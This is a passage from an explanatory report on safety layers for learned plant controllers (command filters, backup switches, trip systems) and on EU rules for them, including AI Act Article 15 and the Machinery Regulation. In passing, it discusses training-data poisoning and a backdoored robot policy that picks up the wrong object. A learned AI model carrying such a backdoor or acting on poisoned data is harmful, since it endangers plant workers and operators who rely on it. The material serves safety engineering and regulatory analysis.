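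A command filter leaves the learned controller in charge but changes unsafe commands. At each step it predicts the next temperature and, if that is more than 5 degrees from the target, makes the smallest change to the command that brings the prediction back within the limit. For example, at 4 degrees above target, the controller computed from falsified records, u = 0.3x, commands 1.2 degrees of heating, which would raise the temperature to 6 degrees above target. The filter reduces the heating to 0.2 degrees, so the temperature rises only to 5. At the next step the controller commands full heating, and the filter replaces it with 1 degree of cooling, which holds the reactor at 5 degrees above target from then on. The filter prevents a runaway without a shutdown, but the temperature never returns to the target, and the bad controller could go unnoticed for months if nobody records how often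 the filter intervenes.

### When the layers share an error

The table shows how these layers respond when the thermometer they all use reads 6 degrees too low, and when a coefficient is 0.1 higher than the engineer's model assumes.

| Layer | Thermometer reads 6 degrees too low | Coefficient is 0.1 too high for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on commands | Still works, because it needs no measurement | On the plant that settles by itself, the largest possible deviation doubles to 15 degrees |
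| Separate safety system | Acts only above 10.5 degrees | The temperature can reach 12.4 degrees before the coolant works |
| Switch to a backup controller | Switches only at 11 degrees | The backup can recover only from below 5 degrees, but one bad command can take the reactor from 5 to 8 |
| Command filter | At 8 degrees it allows more heating, and the reactor passes 10 at the next step | Starting from 4 degrees, the reactor passes 10 after 11 steps, despite full cooling |

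A second, accurate thermometer would restore the safety system's protection in the first case, but not in the second, because there the engineer calculated the trip point from the wrong coefficient. She could instead design for a coefficient of 1.3. The monitor would then have to switch to the backup at about 2.7 degrees rather than 5, which would leave the learned controller a narrower range and cause more unnecessary switches.

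A filter can make things worse if it relies on falsified records. The archive that made the reactor look like −0.8x + u is an example. Under that model, a reactor 8 degrees too hot seems about to become 6.4 degrees too cold, so the filter would require at least 1.4 degrees of heating. The real reactor would then become at least 11 degrees too hot. Engineers therefore need an independent source for the plant model as well as for the readings.

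Protective devices can also act when they shouldn't, as the X-15's yaw-damper cut-out did during the spin. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators from real ones and cause unnecessary shutdowns and safety incidents.

### Advice and binding law

The December 2025 guidance is voluntary. The NSA, one of the US agencies involved, calls its contents recommendations in its announcement (NSA, 2025). By contrast, the law required Waymo to file its report on the flood recall. CISA reminds operators that existing safety and infrastructure regulations still apply to a plant that adopts AI. It also notes that international AI standards mostly concern office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

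Lee gave similar advice in September 2026. He wants operators to list the processes that depend on AI, ask each supplier what happens if it goes out of business, and keep the ability to run without AI. He reports that some companies already put AI into control loops and others are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He also describes a coordinated attack on distributed energy resources in Poland in December 2025, but does not attribute any of the damage to a poisoned or faulty learned controller.

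European law imposes binding duties, but some do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | AI in operational technology | Advice |
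| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk uses in Annex III, including safety components of critical infrastructure | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI in products listed in Annex I, Section A | Binding from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines sold or put into use in the EU | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
| Additional AI requirements for machinery | High-risk AI in machines | The Commission must adopt them; they have to apply by 2 August 2028 |

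### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence their later inputs. High-risk systems must also include measures, where appropriate, against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. This second requirement covers both false plant records and a backdoor in a robot's base model.

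Under the article, robustness "may be achieved" through backup or fail-safe plans, so such plans are optional. The rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn. A controller with fixed parameters also changes its own later measurements, but it would fall under a more general duty to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects robustness with distribution shift and notes that a model's own outputs can cause such a shift. On that reading, the general duty could cover a cloned policy that leads a robot into unfamiliar states.

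Article 15 also requires makers to declare a system's accuracy and the measures they used, but sets no minimum. A maker who declared only a learned controller's accuracy on held-back demonstrations could mislead buyers, because that figure can improve while the controller gets worse, as Simchowitz and colleagues found.

### Which plant controllers count as high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the high-risk category covers safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A controller is therefore not high-risk just because it is used in a power station or waterworks. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines,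 describes the test as narrow because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

The Digital Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Union's explanatory text adds that a system meant only to optimise performance or automate work does not have a safety purpose. A reactor controller meant only to save energy would therefore not qualify by its purpose, but it could still qualify if a wrong command could cause an explosion. To fall under the infrastructure category, it would also have to meet that category's other conditions.

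A maker that sells the first unit of a model before the rules apply can also keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption depends on changes to the design, but a learned controller can become unsafe because the plant around it has changed. Operators who retrain a controller on new data would also need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

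### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's requirements for machinery are more concrete. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could cause a hazard, including while the machine is learning. For the reactor, this would rule out a learned gain that could drift past 2.2 unless something else kept the temperature safe.

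A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must not act outside its defined task and movement space. An arm with a backdoor that picks up the wrong cup would break this rule even if it moved slowly and stayed within reach of its table. It must also be possible to correct such a machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year.

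The regulation requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against both accidental and deliberate corruption, so a manufacturer could not excuse a mislabelled record by showing that no intruder was involved. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. An emergency stop may support other protective measures but not replace them, which makes sense for a fast process where nobody could reach the button in time. These requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

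Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour also need a special conformity assessment. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that learned from data before sale but no longer changes. Most of the robot policies that researchers have poisoned or trained in simulators are likewise fixed during use. The general rules on control faults and corrupted data would apply to a machine with such a network either way.

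The Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the direct scope of Article 15 to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, the existing machinery requirements apply in full from January 2027, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation that follows occupational risks, points out that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

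The Machinery Regulation does not cover all learned controllers. It excludes cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law, machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, and aircraft to the extent that aviation law already covers the same safety requirements. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation, so those requirements would apply to an adaptive flight controller like the X-15's through aviation law.
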